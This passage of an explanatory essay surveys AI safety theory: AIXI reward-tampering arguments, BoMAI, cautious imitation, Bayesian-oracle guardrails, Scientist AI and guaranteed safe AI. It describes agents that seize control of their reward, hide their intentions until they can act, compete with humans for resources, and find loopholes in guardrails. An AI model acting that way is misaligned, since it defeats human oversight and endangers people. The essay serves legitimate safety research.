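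Once the sheet of paper has worked, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Cohen and Hutter argue that more energy could always make the camera a little safer, so the agent would end up competing with people for all available energy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the agent to a bear that does tricks for fish as a cub and takes the fish once it is fully grown. The 2025 paper adds that such an agent would have reason to hide its intentions until it could get away with the plan.

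AIXI, which plans with every program that fits its history, would do the same. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes one such program, in which the reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. That description is correct, so the program will probably come to dominate AIXI's posterior. An inspector who read AIXI's hypotheses would therefore find no error to fix.

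The builders could try to prevent this by lowering the prior probability of the camera hypothesis. In the example, the agent wouldn't run the test if it gave that hypothesis a probability below about 1 in 430,000, a penalty of about 19 bits. But an agent with a longer planning horizon would need a larger penalty, and the builders would have to penalize every program that expresses the same idea. They would also be giving the agent a false belief, which a single accident with the camera could correct.

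Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter change the agent's situation instead. Their agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. Anything it did to the outside world would come too late to affect that reward. When BoMAI expects to learn a lot from exploring, a human mentor is likely to choose its actions for an episode. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor while needing the mentor less and less. With a further assumption, they prove that it eventually learns that nothing it does outside the room can affect its reward. However, the proofs establish little about BoMAI's early behavior, and nobody could run the agent because it has to simulate the entire world under many hypotheses.

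Agents that don't learn from rewards can also have an incentive to thwart human control. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, extend the argument to any sufficiently capable agent that plans over the long term. They think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, and propose that regulators ban developers from building such agents.

### Do developers train anything like AIXI?

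In 2026 a critic of AIXI Labs, a new organization that studies the safety of AIXI-like agents, objected that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers face. AIXI's goal is reward by definition, while developers use reward as a signal for the behavior they want. They first train a model on human text, which may make it easier to predict how the model will generalize. They then reward it on separate tasks with a clear end, where people can judge the results and the model has little access to the reward mechanism. The critic thinks a useful theory should start from agents that try to work out what someone wants.

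*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, an essay that defends the theory, concedes part of this. It grants that reinforcement learning produces a policy with no separate planner to inspect, and that the policy may pursue some stand-in for reward. But it expects companies to keep training models during jobs that last for weeks, with many reward-based updates. It suggests that a model that generalizes well from such training should end up behaving rather like AIXI.

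The critic is right that nobody can derive a language model's behavior from a theorem about AIXI. But the training the critic describes is reassuring because, like BoMAI, it uses short episodes and a protected reward. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make the episodes longer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also cites experiments from 2024 in which language models showed weak forms of reward tampering, though only in scenarios that researchers had designed to allow it.

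### An imitator that asks for help

An agent with a list of separate hypotheses can check whether they disagree, rather than always choosing the action that looks best on average. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) use this to build an agent that copies a person and asks for help when it is unsure what that person would do.

The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and ranks them from most to least probable. A model counts as a leading model if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The imitator then calculates

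probability of taking action a = the lowest probability that any leading model gives to a;

probability of asking = 1 − the sum of these probabilities over all actions.

Suppose the demonstrator has written 2, 4, 8. With α at 5%, doubling and the polynomial n² − n + 2 are both leading models. Doubling gives 16 a probability of 1 and 14 a probability of 0, while the polynomial does the opposite. Every number therefore has a lowest probability of 0, so the imitator is certain to ask. If the demonstrator then writes 16, only doubling is left, and the imitator can write 32 and 64 without asking. When the models partly disagree, the imitator asks some of the time. If one model of a driver gives a left turn 70% and a right turn 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator turns left 60% of the time, turns right 30% and asks 10%.

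Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommended restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specified four features, such as whether the restaurant had a Michelin star, and the agent varied them at random with fixed probabilities for each client. There were 3^12 = 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. About 12,300 of those steps required a recommendation, so the imitator made about 96% of the recommendations itself.

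The theory assumes little about the world, which can be arbitrarily complicated and never has to restart after a mistake. With probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior of the true model, the true model always stays among the leading ones. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that events extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. They also prove that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help less and less often.

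These bounds are numerically very loose, however. The travel-agent test used an α of 10^(-14), which makes the chance of losing the true model less than one in a hundred million. With the same settings, the upper bound on the sum of the cubed asking probabilities is about 2 × 10^50. That sum can't exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps anyway, so the theorem doesn't explain why the imitator needed so little help.

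Two other limits matter more for safety. The demonstrator has to match one of the models exactly, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person. Because the agent only learns to do what the demonstrator would do, it also doesn't offer a way to get safe plans that no person would have thought of.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A guardrail can apply the same idea to actions that another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of plausible theories of the world, one of which is correct, though we don't know which. The average of their estimates of an action's risk could be lower than the correct theory's estimate, but the highest estimate can't be.

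For example, suppose each rule for the sequence 2, 4, 8 also predicts whether some action would cause harm, and only the polynomial predicts harm.

| Rule | Posterior | Share of the combined posterior down to this row | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the previous number | 88% | 100% | 0% |
| n² − n + 2 | 11% | 11% | 100% |
| Repeat the list 2, 4, 8 | 1% | 1.4% | 0% |

The average chance of harm is 11%, so a system that accepted risks of up to 15% would take the action. With α at 5%, the first two rules are plausible according to the third column. The guardrail uses the higher of their two estimates of harm, 100%, and forbids the action. If the next number is 16, the polynomial is no longer plausible and the action becomes acceptable after a short delay. If the next number is 14, the guardrail has prevented the harm.

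In general, let δ be the risk of failure that the designer accepts. The result is that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the maximum of P(harm | theory i) over all leading theories i,

for every action and at every time. This works because a true theory seldom loses much weight. It generates the data, so only bad luck can make the data look improbable under it. If it starts with a prior of 10%, the chance that its posterior ever falls below 0.5% is at most 5%.

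Bengio and colleagues also give a version for data sampled independently from one fixed source. It picks the single theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm, and uses that theory's estimate. This is guaranteed to work only after some unknown amount of data. In the table, it picks the polynomial and reports a 100% risk. But if doubling predicted a 20% chance of harm instead of zero, its product would be about 18%, which beats the polynomial's 11%. The reported risk would then fall to 20% because one theory predicted a higher chance of harm.

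The stronger guarantee has a drawback too, because it can make the agent overcautious. For the polynomial, whose prior is 2^(-13), a δ of 5% requires an α of less than one in 160,000. Any rule that fits the data and is up to about 17 bits longer than doubling could then forbid an action. One such rule might be "double, and this action causes harm", which no number in the sequence can contradict. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

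They tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones (1,024 possibilities) determined each lever's average payout. The machine "exploded" if a payout exceeded a threshold, so the most profitable levers were also the most dangerous. The guardrail blocked nearly everything when α was close to 0, but when α was close to 1 it blocked little and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment shows that the designer can choose how cautious the guardrail is, but gives no clear evidence that looking for the most cautious theory works better than averaging the risk.

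Small risks also accumulate. If a guardrail allows a 10% risk of explosion per action, 25 actions at that limit would give the machine a 93% chance of exploding. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per action.

The cautious approach can help with the problem of the box and the camera. Suppose one theory says that harm occurs when people are hurt, and another that it occurs when a computer records that people are hurt. While the record is accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so more data won't separate them. If α is small enough, both remain plausible. The guardrail can then block an attempt to falsify the record, because the attempt is harmful under the first theory. But if an attempt succeeded, the false record would count as evidence against the true theory.

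### When the true theory is missing

The guarantee fails if no hypothesis on the list is true. For example, 2, 4 and 8 are also the maximum numbers of pieces a cake can be cut into with one, two and three straight cuts, but with four cuts the maximum is 15. If the search never found this rule, neither the average nor the most cautious estimate would include it. An action could be safe under all three listed rules, and the guardrail would report no risk. The error would become apparent only when 15 appeared, which might be after the action.

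This failure is more likely in small languages, and no computer can search every program in a general-purpose language. A cautious agent also needs a fairly accurate posterior. If an approximation gave the polynomial a probability of 0.1% instead of 11%, it would fall below an α of 1% and could no longer block any action.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, considers such errors in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He starts with a Solomonoff-style prior over programs and a rule that rejects any action if a plausible program predicts major harm. Because nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, he proposes training a neural network to approximate it. Including a wrong hypothesis would only make such a system overcautious, and more training could correct slightly inaccurate probabilities. The serious danger is a missing hypothesis, which sampling from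 the network won't reveal because the network almost never produces it.

Bengio suggests searching more widely than the network would on its own and making sure the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. It might then miss only theories that people have also missed. This would be an improvement, but a system much more capable than people will often act in situations that no human theory covers.

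A planner makes approximation errors more dangerous. If a guardrail misjudges one action in a million, the error will seldom matter when an agent picks actions at random. But an agent that searches through millions of plans for the one with the highest reward may find exactly the plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from learning such loopholes.

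### Scientist AI

Bengio now leads the research at LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing these ideas into a system called Scientist AI. The system is designed to estimate a Bayesian posterior using neural networks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the main network, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true.

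The Predictor learns from text that another component has rewritten. If a web page says "AI will never surpass humans", the training data record that a certain person wrote this on a certain date. The Predictor still has to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. A model that only continued the text would learn to produce such claims, whereas the Predictor is supposed to explain why people make them. For harder questions, a second network, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. People can read these steps, but the probabilities come from the Predictor's weights.

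The most important restriction is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a bank will fail, and the prediction makes customers withdraw their money. If trainers rewarded the forecaster because the bank then failed, it could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. The Predictor instead learns from a fixed data set. Separate code takes any actions the system needs, and a guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much.

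Bengio and colleagues argue that training is then very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause a disaster, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If this took 40 wrong answers, each an independent accident with a probability of 10%, the probability of all 40 would be 10^(-40).

Those numbers are only an illustration, and the independence is doubtful because a neural network's errors can have a common cause. In the experiment described earlier, training GPT-4o to write insecure code made its answers hostile on many unrelated subjects. Scientist AI's training should remove some common causes, since it treats people's goals as facts to explain and doesn't reward the model for winning approval. But the proof assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare and that training doesn't favor them by accident. The paper gives reasons for these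 assumptions, and LawZero proposes experiments to test them.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes further and says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Its result is narrower, covering hidden goals in the Predictor but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents that contain a Predictor. Whether the Predictor would be accurate enough to be useful is a separate question. Bengio and colleagues specify what the component that rewrites the text has to achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it.

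A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* questioned whether predictors and agents are as different as the proposal implies. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but if another program plays the move with the highest rating, the two together play chess. LawZero's more recent overview treats agency as a matter of degree and proposes limiting both a system's goals and its ability to act. That answers the objection for the Predictor by itself, but anyone who connected it to a planner would again have to rely on the guardrail.

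### Proofs and standalone world models

Some researchers want more than an estimate of risk. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a world model, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy violates the specification. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs related work called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. Bengio describes Dalrymple's version of the cautious guardrail as a neural network that proves mathematically that an action's probability of harm is within a set limit under every plausible hypothesis. The network could be opaque, because a machine can check the proof.

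In the proof that a decision tree never loses at a toy version of Pong, the world model is the game's rules, the specification is "don't miss the ball", and the verifier is a proof checker. Outside such games, people would have to write or learn a model of the relevant part of the world and state precisely what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues, in their paper on the Bayesian oracle, call it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out this plan. Even a perfect verifier would approve a disastrous action if the world model left out what made the action disastrous.

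Thane Ruthenis's 2025 research agenda remains closest to the original hope for program induction. It proposed organizing a world model into steps that people can follow. The model would have no goals or planner attached, and people could question it, inspect its answers and decide for themselves what to do. If the agenda succeeded, they could also look directly for missing hypotheses, which is much harder when a network's weights contain the posterior.

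Wyeth objects that the plan needs a revolution in program induction. The evidence so far supports this objection, since no program inductor without a neural network has learned a model of even a small part of everyday life from raw data.

### Theory for the systems that exist

AIXI Labs, which Wyeth helped start in 2026, uses variants of AIXI to describe dangers and safeguards, which it then wants to test on agents based on language models. It doesn't plan to build a program inductor. Its researchers say that language models are the best approximation of AIXI so far, and believe that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long periods will become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful. They acknowledge that they still need to make this claim rigorous. When one early reader worried that the work could help someone build a dangerous agent, the researchers replied that if anything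 they would argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* draws mainly on Cohen's cautious agents and suggests how developers might approximate two of the ideas in a neural network. To limit how far ahead a system plans, they could train it only on short-term feedback. To make it cautious about ambiguity, they could have it recognize inputs unlike its training data, perhaps by comparing the predictions of several networks. If four networks predict that an action is safe and a fifth predicts that it is dangerous, the system could stop and ask. Comparing a few networks is easier than searching all programs, but the safeguard loses its guarantee. Five networks trained on similar data may all miss the same hypothesis, and there is no prior from which to calculate how probable that is.

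AIXI Labs says it would study efficient learning algorithms with provable guarantees if they existed for sufficiently general environments. But it considers the requirement that an algorithm be fast even in the worst case too restrictive, since AI has always relied on learned shortcuts for problems that are intractable in general. It says that basing a theory of safety directly on efficient algorithms would basically mean replacing deep learning.
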